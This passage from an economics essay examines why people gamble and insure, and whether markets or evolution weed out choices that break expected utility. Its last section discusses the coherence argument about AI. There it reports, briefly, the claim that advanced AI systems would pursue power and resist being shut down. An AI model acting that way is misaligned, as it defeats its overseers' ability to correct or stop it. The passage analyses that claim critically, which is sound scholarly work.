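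A more recent price rise gives a rough check on the estimates. The price of a Mega Millions ticket rose from $2 to $5 in April 2025, and over the following year sales in Massachusetts fell from $111 million to $85 million, according to CBS News' *Mega Millions sales down 24% in Massachusetts* (2026). Dividing by the ticket price suggests that people bought about 70% fewer tickets. The earlier estimate implies a 79% fall if jackpots had stayed the same, which is fairly close for such a large change. However, the response to jackpots may have weakened. An official at the Ohio Lottery told the public broadcaster WOSU (2026) that players have "jackpot fatigue" and that an $800 million prize no longer brings a rush for tickets.

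### Why people insure and gamble

Economists have long wondered why the same person would buy house insurance, which reduces her risk, and lottery tickets, which add to it. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed an explanation consistent with expected utility theory. They suggested that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last when people are fairly poor, more than the last over a middle range of wealth, and less again at the top. Someone just below the middle range would then insure against a loss of wealth and also gamble on a gain large enough to change her position in life.

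If Friedman and Savage are right, people should also accept fairly even gambles between large sums in the middle range. Lockwood and colleagues asked 200 people to choose between a sure prize and a gamble that offered a 50% chance of a larger prize but paid slightly less on average. With prizes of hundreds of dollars, 12% chose the gamble. With prizes of hundreds of millions, 2% did, as did 6% of those who had recently bought a lottery ticket. This is evidence against a taste for risk at very high stakes. It isn't decisive against Friedman and Savage, because hundreds of millions of dollars could easily lie in the top range, where they also predict caution.

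Probability weighting offers a simpler answer. People who overweight small chances will overpay both for lottery tickets and for fire insurance. But the same weights can't explain both markets. The weights that Barseghyan and colleagues estimated from insurance deductibles seem to approach 6% or 7% as the chance of a claim nears zero. Someone with logarithmic utility and $1.5 million in lifetime wealth who gave a $70 million jackpot a weight of 6% would pay about $350,000 for a ticket. So either the weights fall steeply somewhere between a 1% chance and a one-in-292-million chance, or people think about insurance and lotteries differently.

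A third answer is that people buy tickets for entertainment. *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* (2014) attributes this view to state governments and some economists, who compare a ticket to admission to a short drama. On this view, poorer people may play more because they can't afford better entertainment. The paper also gives a rival explanation, that people in dire circumstances see the lottery as a last chance to transform their lives. When Lockwood and colleagues asked people in their survey how their lottery spending would change if their income doubled, the average answer was a fall of 1.4%, which gives little support to the idea that low income itself drives spending in either way.

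Enjoyment seems to matter. People who said playing seemed fun spent much more. Adding three questions about people's tastes to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 16% to 36%. However, heavy players may call the lottery fun partly because they play it a lot.

It is hard to tell from sales alone whether people buy lottery tickets for enjoyment or because they overweight small probabilities. If any chance of winning lets a person daydream about being rich, she will behave as if she overweights that chance. The fixed bonus for the jackpot, with little or no response to the second prize, is roughly what we would expect if people buy tickets to daydream.

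In *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020) argue that salience theory also explains why some people seek long shots and avoid rare disasters. Two laboratory experiments supported the theory's prediction that the appeal of a long shot depends on how it compares with the other options. So someone who both insures and gambles may not have Allais-type preferences.

### What racetrack odds can tell apart

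Racetrack betting is a better way to test Friedman and Savage's answer against probability weighting, because bettors can combine simple bets into complicated ones. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on every favourite would have lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting on horses at random 23%, and betting on horses at 100 to 1 or longer about 61%. This pattern, called the favourite-longshot bias, also appears in Britain and Australia and has lasted since a psychologist first described it in 1949.

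Bettors might back long shots because they like risk or because they overweight small chances. We can't tell which from bets on a single winner, because either a utility curve or a weighting curve can fit any set of odds perfectly. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at exactas, bets on which horse will come first and which second.

Suppose one horse is at 4 to 1 to win, and another is at 6 to 1 to come second if the first wins. If bettors overweight small chances but value money at face value, the payouts multiply. A dollar becomes $5 if the first horse wins and $35 if the other then comes second, so the exacta should pay 34 to 1. A bettor who likes risk will accept less, because the combined bet is riskier than either of its parts. On the utility curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to single-winner bets, she would accept about 29 to 1.

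The weighting model better predicted the prices of exactas and two other kinds of combined bet. This is evidence against the Friedman-Savage answer, at least at racetracks. It also counts against some versions of the entertainment answer, because bettors who enjoy the thrill or the bragging rights of a win at long odds should bet like people who like risk.

Snowberg and Wolfers call the explanation they favor "misperceptions", but they point out that the probability weights could also reflect bettors' preferences. Racetrack odds can't be used to distinguish the two, and neither can choices of insurance deductibles.

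The successful model also assumes that bettors weight the first and second horses' chances separately and then multiply the results. The trader with the card and the wheel could not exploit people who do this, because he needs customers who treat the two stages as a single chance.

The harm is again an unfavourable price. American tracks pool the stakes, take a cut and divide the rest among the winners, so people who bet on long shots partly subsidise those who bet on favourites. But the subsidy isn't large enough to make favourites profitable, and Snowberg and Wolfers found no simple strategy that made money. They also found no significant evidence that bettors turn to long shots in the last race of the day to win back their losses, though smaller studies had reported this. In experiments, gamblers do often abandon their plans to stop after losing.

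### Stocks, options and sports bets

Some shares also resemble lottery tickets, with low, volatile prices and a small chance of a very large gain. *Stock loan lotteries and individual investor performance* (Moore, 2018) summarises a 2009 study by Alok Kumar, which found that individual investors hold large positions in such shares. These shares underperform the market, and poor, inexperienced and less educated investors are especially likely to hold them.

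Turan Bali, Nusret Cakici and Robert Whitelaw found a similar pattern in *Maxing Out* (2011). Each month, they ranked American shares by their largest one-day gain in the previous month. The top tenth then earned over one percentage point a month less than the bottom tenth, as one would expect if investors overpay for the chance of another jump.

Some investors seem to trade partly to gamble. Moore cites evidence that individual investors trade less when local lottery jackpots rise, and that share trading in Taiwan fell substantially after the government legalised gambling. But Lockwood and colleagues found that large jackpots had almost no effect on sales of other lottery games, which are surely closer substitutes than shares.

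A lottery-like share may not have an unfavourable price in the strict sense, because it can lag the market and still make money on average. It is also not a dominated choice, since it will sometimes beat the market. Its owner gives up some average return for a small chance of a large gain, and may not know how much she is giving up.

Short-dated options are more clearly expensive. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. A low-priced option that expires within days usually ends up worthless but occasionally pays many times its price. Svetlana Bryzgalova, Anna Pavlova and Taisiya Sikorskaya found in 2023 that American retail investors prefer cheap weekly options and lose money on them on average. The gap between the buying and selling prices of these options averages 12.6%. Someone who bought one and immediately sold it back would lose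 that amount for certain. But investors hold their options in the hope that the price will move, so they are paying an unfavourable price, not being money-pumped.

Overconfidence or enjoyment of the game seems to explain ordinary sports bets better than the overweighting of small chances. At standard American odds, a bettor risks $110 to win $100 on a roughly even contest, and loses 4.5% of her stake on average. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives a 50% chance a weight of only 42%, so someone who followed it would turn the bet down even without any extra dislike of losses.

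Parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win, are closer to lottery tickets. A parlay on four even contests at standard odds pays about 13 times the stake, but the bettor wins only one time in 16 and loses 17% of the stake on average. Each added bet increases the bookmaker's margin and lowers the chance of winning into the range that people overweight.

Sports bettors can easily make dominated choices, such as accepting worse odds on a team than another bookmaker is offering. A bettor who bet $110 to win $100 on each side of the same game would lose $10 whoever won. But bookmakers don't need customers to do either to make money. Scott Baker and colleagues, in *Gambling Away Stability* (2024), followed household spending as American states legalised online sports betting. The new bets did not replace other gambling. Households saved and invested less, and those already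 short of money ran up more credit card debt.

### Exploitation or a willing purchase

Critics of lotteries say that states exploit people who are bad at maths or can't control their spending. Kearney's *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior* found that households pay for tickets by cutting non-gambling spending, including food and rent, rather than by gambling less elsewhere. Advertising can also mislead. Fortune (2024) reported that advertised jackpots, which are totals paid out over decades, were more than double the lump sum that winners nearly always take.

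The big games have also changed as one would expect if sellers were facing people who overweight tiny chances, although none has gone as far as the theoretical one-in-a-million ticket. Between 2010–11 and 2018–19, longer odds helped raise the average jackpot from $37 million to $103 million in cash value, while players got back a smaller share of the ticket price. But states have not taken as much money from players as they could across all their games. Scratch cards, which pay back a larger share, grew from 38% of sales in 1995 to 65% in 2019.

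Lockwood and colleagues tried to measure how much lottery spending is a mistake. They asked people about self-control, financial knowledge, statistical reasoning and beliefs about the lottery, and compared the answers with what each person spent. They estimate that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if they had perfect self-control, the financial and statistical skills of the best scorers, and correct beliefs about the returns. This estimate is based on correlations, so it doesn't prove that the mistakes cause the spending. The estimated reduction was slightly larger for households with incomes under $50,000 (46%) than for those with incomes over $100,000 (40%).

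One common mistake reduces lottery spending. The average person thought that lotteries paid back 29% of sales, when the true figure was 60%. By the same method, telling everyone the correct payout would raise spending by roughly a tenth. This counts against the claim that lotteries depend on players not knowing how bad the deal is.

Defenders of lotteries can also point out that few players wish they played less. In the survey, 71% said they played the right amount, and more said they played too little than too much. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery?*, Lockwood says he started out sceptical but became convinced that people really enjoy playing. He would probably leave existing lotteries in place.

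The published paper concludes that the current multi-state games increase welfare overall but may harm heavy spenders. This conclusion depends on how much of players' overweighting of small chances is a mistake. The draft's model treats about 30% of the gap between decision weight and probability as a mistake and the rest as something players value, such as the pleasure of imagining a win. If the mistaken share were about two-thirds, lotteries would do more harm than good. Readers who consider all of the overweighting a mistake should therefore reject the conclusion, and those who consider it a legitimate preference should find lotteries more beneficial than the paper does. In a University of Chicago poll of leading economists, 23% thought state lotteries increase welfare, 28% disagreed, and 45% were uncertain or had no opinion.

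Both sides have a reasonable case because they mostly describe different players. Someone who buys a ticket when the jackpot is large loses a few dollars and may well get her money's worth from daydreaming about winning. But a player who spends $1,000 a year and wishes she could stop is harmed by her own standards, even though no one has led her through a money pump. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that monthly spending limits could help by restraining the heaviest players without affecting most others.

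## Firms, traders and whether markets drive out other ways of choosing

If losses push anyone towards expected utility, it should be professional traders and firms. They take risks for a living, often against people who would profit from their mistakes. Households that overpay for insurance or lottery tickets, by contrast, usually lose a small part of their income each year and carry on.

### Professional traders

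In 2005, the economists John List and Michael Haigh gave a version of Allais's two choices to students and to professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The sure prize was $7 and the top prize $10. Some people in both groups chose as Allais predicted, but the traders did so less often than the students. Abel (2025) uses the experiment to support his own unorthodox theory in *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*. He reports that the two groups behaved almost identically in the simple choices and differed only in the more complex one.

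The result suggests that fewer traders than students could be money-pumped. But $10 is very little to a professional trader, and in Nairobi the Allais pattern was much stronger when the prizes were worth months of income. The comparison also can't show whether trading taught these people to choose differently or whether people who already chose that way became traders and kept their jobs.

Experience doesn't remove every departure from expected utility. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List tested 54 floor traders for a tendency to dislike losses and judge each bet separately. In this kind of test, people bet repeatedly, with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. A person who counts losses one and a half times as heavily as gains would value a single $1 bet at $0.83 − $1.00 = −$0.17 and refuse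 it. Three such bets together have an 8 in 27 chance of losing $3, and their possible gains are worth $1.39 on average. The same person would value the three bets at $1.39 − $1.33 = $0.06 and accept them. Such people therefore bet less when they see the result of every bet than when they see results in batches. The traders showed this pattern more strongly than students did. This behavior comes from loss aversion and a narrow view of each bet rather than from a violation of independence, but it costs them money on average.

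Abbink and Rockenbach (2005) compared students with professional traders from a German bank in an experiment with share options. Suppose a share costs $100 and will soon be worth either $120 or $80. An option to buy it at $100 will then pay $20 or nothing. You can get the same payoffs by buying half a share with $10 of your own money and $40 borrowed without interest. The option is therefore worth $10, however likely the share is to rise. Someone who pays $14 for it because a rise seems likely has made a dominated choice, and the seller can buy half a share in the same way and keep $4 for certain.

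The students' valuations depended on the probabilities, although they learned to exploit more of these price differences with experience. The professionals' valuations depended less on the probabilities, but they performed worse than the students overall. Abbink and Rockenbach suggest that the professionals relied more on intuition and less on analysis, even though they knew the theory better.

Experience helps more clearly in ordinary buying and selling. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, a review of field experiments, describes markets that List ran at sports memorabilia conventions, where more experienced traders earned more. In small markets of children, experienced traders achieved 89% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 49% for inexperienced ones. According to the review, these results are consistent with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that markets weed out poor traders.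 But they are equally consistent with traders learning from experience, and none of these traders had to choose between gambles.

### Firms that refuse good risks

Evidence on firms is thinner. The economist Richard Thaler asked 23 executives from the same company whether they would accept a project for their own division with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said they would, but the chief executive, who was in the room, wanted all 23 projects. If their results were independent, the 23 projects would make $11.5 million on average, with less than a 5% chance of an overall loss.

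The executives would cost the company $10 million on average by refusing 20 projects. But nobody would take this money from the company, and the executives' answers don't show that they had Allais-type preferences. An executive who expects a small bonus for success and serious trouble for failure may maximise her own expected utility by refusing the project.

Companies also buy insurance against losses they could easily afford. David Mayers and Clifford Smith pointed out in 1982 that risk aversion explains this poorly, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Companies may instead want to reduce taxes, avoid the costs of bankruptcy or use the insurer's expertise in handling claims. In the early 1990s, the oil company BP decided to keep insuring many of its smaller losses but bear most losses above $10 million itself. Insurers were good at settling small claims and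 had little to offer on enormous ones, so this policy made sense even though a company insuring to reduce risk would be expected to do the opposite. So a company that insures small risks isn't necessarily overweighting small probabilities.

No known study shows a firm being money-pumped through Allais-type preferences. This is only weak evidence that firms are immune, because firms have little reason to publicise such losses and few researchers seem to have looked for them.

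### Who still has money in the long run

According to the market selection hypothesis, traders who choose badly lose money to those who choose well, until they own too little to affect the market. This general argument doesn't depend on observing anyone being money-pumped. Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of the hypothesis in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended it in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In their results, accurate beliefs and patience determine which traders survive.

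The proof is easiest to follow with two expected-utility maximisers, Ann and Beth, in a *complete* market, meaning one where people can bet on every possible event at every future date. Each woman keeps buying claims on an event until one more dollar's worth is no longer worth its price to her. At any date t, this implies that

(β_A^t × P_A × u′_A) / (β_B^t × P_B × u′_B) = a constant

Here β is how much a woman values utility in the next period relative to this one, P is the probability she originally gave to everything that has happened so far, and u′ is the value to her of another dollar of consumption.

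Suppose the two are equally patient, but only Ann's beliefs are correct. As events accumulate, the probability Ann gave to what has happened keeps growing relative to the probability Beth gave. To keep the ratio constant, the value of an extra dollar to Beth must keep growing relative to its value to Ann. If the economy's total output is limited, this can happen only if Beth's consumption shrinks towards zero.

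For example, suppose both have logarithmic utility and bet on a fair coin that Beth thinks has a 60% chance of landing heads. Beth's consumption relative to Ann's will typically halve every 34 tosses. If she thinks the chance is 52%, halving takes about 870 tosses, so with one toss a year a small mistake could persist for many generations. Beth can also make up for her mistake by saving more. With the 60% belief, a β of 0.97 against Ann's 0.95 would keep her in the market and eventually drive Ann out.

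Beth is not being money-pumped. She considers each bet a good one, and she would get rich if the coin kept landing heads. Her attitude to risk also doesn't affect whether she survives, because the argument holds for almost any risk-averse utility function. Blume and Easley add that, all else equal, traders who learn from evidence survive better if they start by considering fewer possibilities, provided the truth is one of them. Blume and Easley later showed that the known conditions for survival were necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still vanish.

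Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, note that when the economy grows, survival also depends on a trader's attitude to risk, as in models by Leonid Kogan and colleagues and by Hongjun Yan. Suppose everyone has correct beliefs and is equally patient, and the economy grows steadily at 2% a year. Most people have logarithmic utility, but one woman has a relative risk aversion of 5. Extra money loses its value to her faster as she gets richer, so she has less reason to save for a prosperous future. Her consumption grows by only 0.4% a year, and after a century her share of the economy has fallen by about 80%. Her share keeps shrinking towards zero even though she maximises expected utility and makes no mistakes.

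The result can also fail in *incomplete* markets, where people cannot bet on everything. Blume and Easley show that the form of people's utility functions can affect who survives in these markets. Someone with wrong beliefs may never get the chance to bet on them, or may save more because of them. Guerdjikova and Sciubba cite proofs that a trader with correct beliefs can vanish and one with incorrect beliefs can survive. Real markets are incomplete. For example, people cannot sell shares in their future wages, so someone who loses all her savings on bad bets still gets paid next month.

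### Traders who don't maximise expected utility

Everyone in the standard proof maximises expected utility, so it can't show that markets drive out people who don't. Other economists have added such people to the model, mostly people who dislike unknown odds.

Scott Condie showed in 2008 that traders who judge every option by its worst plausible odds usually vanish, even if the true odds are among those they consider. They behave as if they believed the worst odds, and so lose money in the same way as Beth. They survive if the economy's total output is certain, because everyone can then insure fully and the odds no longer matter to these traders. But prices are then the same as if everyone maximised expected utility.

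Guerdjikova and Sciubba studied traders with a milder dislike of unknown odds, who had correct beliefs and were as patient as the expected-utility maximisers around them. Where the economy as a whole was risky and the odds kept changing, so that nobody could learn them, this dislike made the traders act as if their beliefs were wrong, which cost them money, but it could also make them save more. If the dislike weakened enough as they got richer, they saved most when they were poor, which gave them a chance of surviving and influencing prices indefinitely. If the dislike stayed constant in absolute terms, they could expect to vanish.

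*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies people with *recursive preferences*, which allow a person's dislike of risk to differ from her dislike of consuming more in some years than in others. In ordinary expected utility, a single number determines both (QuantEcon, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*). Borovička found that people with less accurate beliefs can survive, or even end up with nearly all the wealth, under a broad range of plausible assumptions. An investor who is too optimistic about shares buys more of them and so earns a higher average return. She may also save more because she expects her savings to grow quickly.

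David Easley and Liyan Yang came closer to prospect theory in 2015 with a model of loss-averse investors. Under realistic assumptions, the market eventually drove these investors out, though perhaps slowly, if they differed from others only in their loss aversion. But differences in patience, or in willingness to shift spending between years, could matter more than loss aversion.

None of these models is about Allais-type preferences over known odds, and recursive preferences in their usual form even satisfy independence for one-stage gambles. One can only guess at the effect of Allais-type preferences by extending Condie's reasoning. When her income is uncertain, a woman with rank-dependent preferences acts as if some probabilities differed from their true values. In a complete market, her share of wealth should therefore shrink relative to that of equally patient people who use the true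 odds. The losses would come from ordinary bets that turn out badly on average, and she could offset them by saving more.

### A good bet that ruins an expected-utility maximiser

Selection can also remove people who satisfy every axiom. Suppose people start with $100 each and can repeatedly bet any share of their money on an event with a 60% chance, winning or losing the amount they bet. Someone whose utility equals her wealth gains 20 cents on average from each dollar she bets, so she always bets everything. After 20 rounds, she has a one in 27,000 chance of having more than $100 million and otherwise has nothing, which gives her an average wealth of about $3,800.

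If a person bets a fixed share f of her money each time, her long-run growth rate per round is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds. The typical result assumes 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Share of money bet each time | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
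|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 30% | $33,930 | $437 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

The woman who bets everything took only bets that were in her favour, and she would make the same choices again, so she hasn't been exploited. Her case also doesn't contradict Blume and Easley's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the value of another dollar grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero, so nobody would risk losing everything.

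Anyone who bets close to 20% of her money does well here, whatever she would choose in other gambles. She might make Allais's choices when offered millions, or pay too much for warranties, and her results in this game would be the same. But some probability weighting does hurt results in this game. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives a 60% chance a weight of only 47%, so a risk-averse person who followed it would refuse to bet. She would keep her $100 but fall steadily behind people who bet close to 20%.

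Selection arguably still favours expected utility when bets repeat and compound, because someone who always bets 20% maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, discusses a gamble with an even chance of turning $100 into $150 or $60. The average result is a gain of $5, but a person who repeatedly risked all her money on it would lose about 5% per round in the long run. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse it, and so would someone who just wants her wealth to grow. This kind of selection doesn't affect how people choose in gambles that come up once or involve trivial sums.

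### Evolution and shared risks

Evolution is a longer-running selection process than markets, and it may also favour some attitudes to risk over others. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that the attitudes it favours depend on whether individuals face their risks separately or together. In a constant environment, evolution favours maximising the expected number of offspring, which is a form of expected utility. In a changing environment, it favours individuals who dislike shared risks more than separate ones. These individuals violate expected utility and may even choose plainly worse odds.

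Suppose one type of animal has an even chance of leaving one or three offspring, independently for each individual. Another type has an even chance of leaving one or three and a half, but the weather determines the outcome for all of them at once. An individual who looked only at her own odds would prefer to be the second type. But the first type doubles in number each generation, because good and bad luck average out across individuals. The second multiplies by 3.5 in good years and by one in bad years, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 1.87 every generation. After 20 generations, the first type will have about a million descendants per original member, while the second will typically have about 276,000.

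Whether this violates expected utility depends on what counts as an outcome. Heller and Nehama describe two ways of representing the behaviour that evolution favours. In the first, an individual values offspring by their number when the risk is hers alone and by the logarithm of that number when the risk is shared. In the second, she maximises her expected number of offspring relative to the rest of the population, so her behaviour again maximises an average.

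Later models complicate Robson's result. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, disasters that kill part of a population at once produce behaviour that departs from expected utility, but changes in birth and death rates do not. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, find conditions under which shared risks to the fertility of young adults make a population grow faster, so evolution need not favour avoiding them.

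*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* (Price and Jones, 2020) connects evolution directly to probability weighting. It starts with herders in northern Kenya, who can keep goats or camels. Goat herds grow three times as fast but lose more animals to drought. Households that keep only goats have a 0.4% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with nearly 70% for those with a mixed herd of mostly camels, because one disastrous year can undo any number of good ones, as with the 60% bet.

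In Price and Jones's model, evolution gives people desires that track how food and other goods affect survival and fertility in a given period. These desires can't account for how results vary from year to year. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes corrects this, and a person who does so can make Allais's choices. But the conclusion holds only if evolution can't correct the desires themselves, since a suitable utility function could make the weights unnecessary. The model also explains only the pessimistic part of people's probability weighting, not the extra weight that lottery players give to the best outcome.

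### Losing money, learning and being replaced

When people say that markets punish irrational choices, they may mean that the chooser loses wealth, that she learns to choose differently, or that someone else replaces her. These processes work at different speeds and favour different behaviour.

Losing wealth reduces a person's influence on prices without changing how she chooses. The effect is strongest for people who keep betting a large part of what they own. A lottery player who loses $400 a year out of her wages can go on doing so all her life. Even in a complete market, where people could bet away all their future income, small errors take centuries to reduce their influence much.

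A person learns to choose differently only if she notices the loss and connects it to her own choices. The subjects in the pump experiments could make that connection because the experimenters took their money immediately and repeatedly. An executive who turns down a good project never finds out how it would have gone. A household that overpays for a low deductible sees only an annual bill and perhaps, once a decade, a claim that makes the policy seem worthwhile.

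Replacement can be much faster, since a bank can dismiss a trader after one bad year and a firm can lose its customers to a rival. Households are largely exempt, because a family that buys too many warranties still controls its own finances. Training an AI system is closer to replacement or learning than to losing wealth, because the system usually has no money of its own.

But replacement depends on how employers and investors judge results, and over short periods they may reward luck. Suppose 1,000 traders start with $100 each and bet everything on the 60% event in every round, while another 1,000 start with the same amount and bet 20% of their money each time. After five rounds, about 78 of the first group will still have money, and each will have $3,200. Nobody in the second group can have more than $249. An investor who then hired the most successful traders would choose only people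 who bet everything, and each of them would have a 40% chance of losing all the investor's money in the next round.

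## The argument that exploitation will make AI systems coherent

Some AI researchers expect exploitation to put pressure on AI systems, as it does on traders and firms, and expect that pressure to be strong enough to turn them into expected-utility maximisers. They care about this coherence argument because it would help them predict how advanced systems will behave. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, notes that its supporters typically infer that such systems will pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist being shut down.

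### The argument and Yudkowsky's pennies

Thornley traces the argument to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which holds that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design from John von Neumann's work on economics. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent does not maximise expected utility, someone who knows its preferences can lead it through trades that leave it worse off whatever happens.
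2. Capable AI systems will not stay open to such losses, because they or their developers will remove the weakness.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore act as expected-utility maximisers.

"Act as" means that an observer could describe the system's choices with a utility function and a set of probabilities, whether or not the system calculates either.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based the best-known illustration on a version of Allais's choices. In *The Allais Paradox* (2008), the first choice is between a certain $24,000 and a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000, and the second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Many people choose the certain $24,000 in the first and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. In his game, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the player wins nothing unless it shows 34 or less. If the game continues, a switch determines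 the prize at 12:05. Setting A gives $24,000, and setting B gives the 33-in-34 chance of $27,000.

The switch starts at A, so before noon you have a 34% chance of $24,000. You prefer B at those odds, so you pay a penny to move the switch. If the game continues, you face the first choice and pay another penny to move it back. In total, you lose one penny if the game ends early and two if it continues. This is the same scheme as the one with the card and the wheel, except that a die replaces the card.

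In a comment on his follow-up post, *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why the preference flips. Under expected utility, the step from 33% to 34% must count as much as the step from 99% to certainty. If you weight these steps differently, any news that changes the probabilities, such as the result of a die roll, can reverse your preference.

An early commenter on the first post gave the sophisticated chooser's reply. She knew that she would pay to move the switch back, so she would leave it at A and save the money. Another commenter was happy to pay both pennies and compared them to an insurance premium. Two cents is less than a millionth of $24,000, so at that price the example shows an inconsistency but not a reason to fix it.

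Yudkowsky's later essay on the website Arbital, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues more generally that a large family of theorems all point towards expected utility, and that an agent that departs from it must somewhere be "shooting itself in the foot". He concedes that his demonstrations are not proofs and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a powerful machine will still look coherent to humans if its inconsistencies are too subtle for them to detect. That may be so, but humans can't exploit a flaw they can't detect, so the pressure to remove it would have to come from somewhere else, such as other AI systems.

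### Can someone exploit every other agent?

Thornley's objection to the first premise is that no theorem establishes it. He goes through the results that people usually cite:

| Result | What it shows | What the premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent that satisfies certain axioms acts as an expected-utility maximiser | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
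| Dutch book arguments | Incoherent probabilities allow a sure loss | Any restriction on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

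The Arbital essay calls the last of these, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, the real argument for expected utility. Allais-type preferences are complete and transitive, so Thornley's objection to the theorem's assumptions doesn't help them. But they can satisfy the theorem without maximising expected utility at the stated probabilities, because it requires only that *some* probabilities make the policy optimal. Suppose a coin decides which of Allais's two choices a person will face, and she plans to take the safer option after heads and the riskier one after tails. No other plan does at least as well with every ticket and better with some. Her plan would also maximise expected utility for someone who believed that the losing ticket was likelier to come up after heads than after tails. She doesn't believe this, but the theorem doesn't require her to.

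Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but Thornley points out that they need further assumptions, and his objection focuses on completeness. A woman may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, so she has a gap in her preferences. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, this rule never makes her act against a preference.

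This is a counterexample to the first premise, since she doesn't maximise expected utility and nobody can pump her. It helps the woman with the card and the wheel much less, because she has no gap in her preferences and wants to accept the trader's offer of $3,000. The rule also no longer covers her case, because the trader turns over the card between his two offers. Thornley limited the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved between choices, after a commenter showed that it could make people refuse sensible trades following bad luck. She has to rely on resolute choice, or on Cubitt and Sugden's proof that someone can avoid every pump without consistent preferences.

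In the comments, several people objected to the post's title because the theorems do exist and concern coherence in some sense. Thornley replied that the first premise remains false whatever the theorems are called. Another objection was that nobody holds the extreme view he attacks, because a powerful AI could obviously violate an axiom in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that his point was instead that some agents are safe even in principle.

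A better reply is that an agent that remembers what it has turned down, and acts accordingly, will look more and more like one with complete preferences. Thornley accepts this for an agent with a wide enough range of past choices, but says that it may take very long or never happen. One commenter argued that expected-utility maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers who search for the most powerful system they can build will probably end up close to one. This may be right, but the argument doesn't depend on exploitation.

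Thornley conceded that advanced AI systems may have a reason to become transitive, after a commenter described a money pump that works on an agent with certain intransitive preferences if the agent doesn't know which trades are coming. Thornley had assumed that the agent does know. That assumption is fair for judging whether preferences are irrational, but he came to doubt it for predictions about AI. It also matters for Allais-type preferences, because a sophisticated ticket holder avoids the pump only if she expects the trader's second offer. If the offer surprises her, she pays both fees.

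Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a different fault in the first premise. He accepts that money-pump arguments exist for transitivity and independence, and suspects, against Thornley, that the one for completeness works too. But nobody has found one for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. This looks odd, but the agent avoids a risk in exchange for the penny, so it has no sure loss. Bales's objection shows that the premise is too broad, but not that Allais-type preferences are safe from money pumps, since they usually satisfy continuity and violate independence.

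### Would capable systems stop being exploitable?

Bales's case against the second premise matters more here. Supporters of the premise argue that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, that competition will eliminate the weaker ones, and that exploitable systems are less competent. Bales agrees that this effort will probably make systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them fully immune, because immunity has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they seem.

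Protection from exploitation benefits a system only if someone would otherwise exploit it. That person would have to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. They could also give the system false information, as fraudsters do, or profit from knowing more than it does, as investors do, and both methods work on expected-utility maximisers too. Effort to satisfy the axioms could often do more good elsewhere, such as in teaching the system more about finance. Calculating expected utility over a detailed picture of the world also quickly becomes impossible, so any real system will need shortcuts that violate the axioms somewhere.

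Bales adds a drawback of coherence that arises when AI systems design their successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences might pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C. The same reasoning applies to independence. If a system makes Allais's choices, any successor that maximizes expected utility would make at least one of them differently, which is wrong by the first system's preferences.

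He also points to successful institutions that have stayed exploitable. Three directors with consistent individual preferences can, as a majority, prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though firms face fierce competition. Either nobody exploits the cycle or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm from exploitation.

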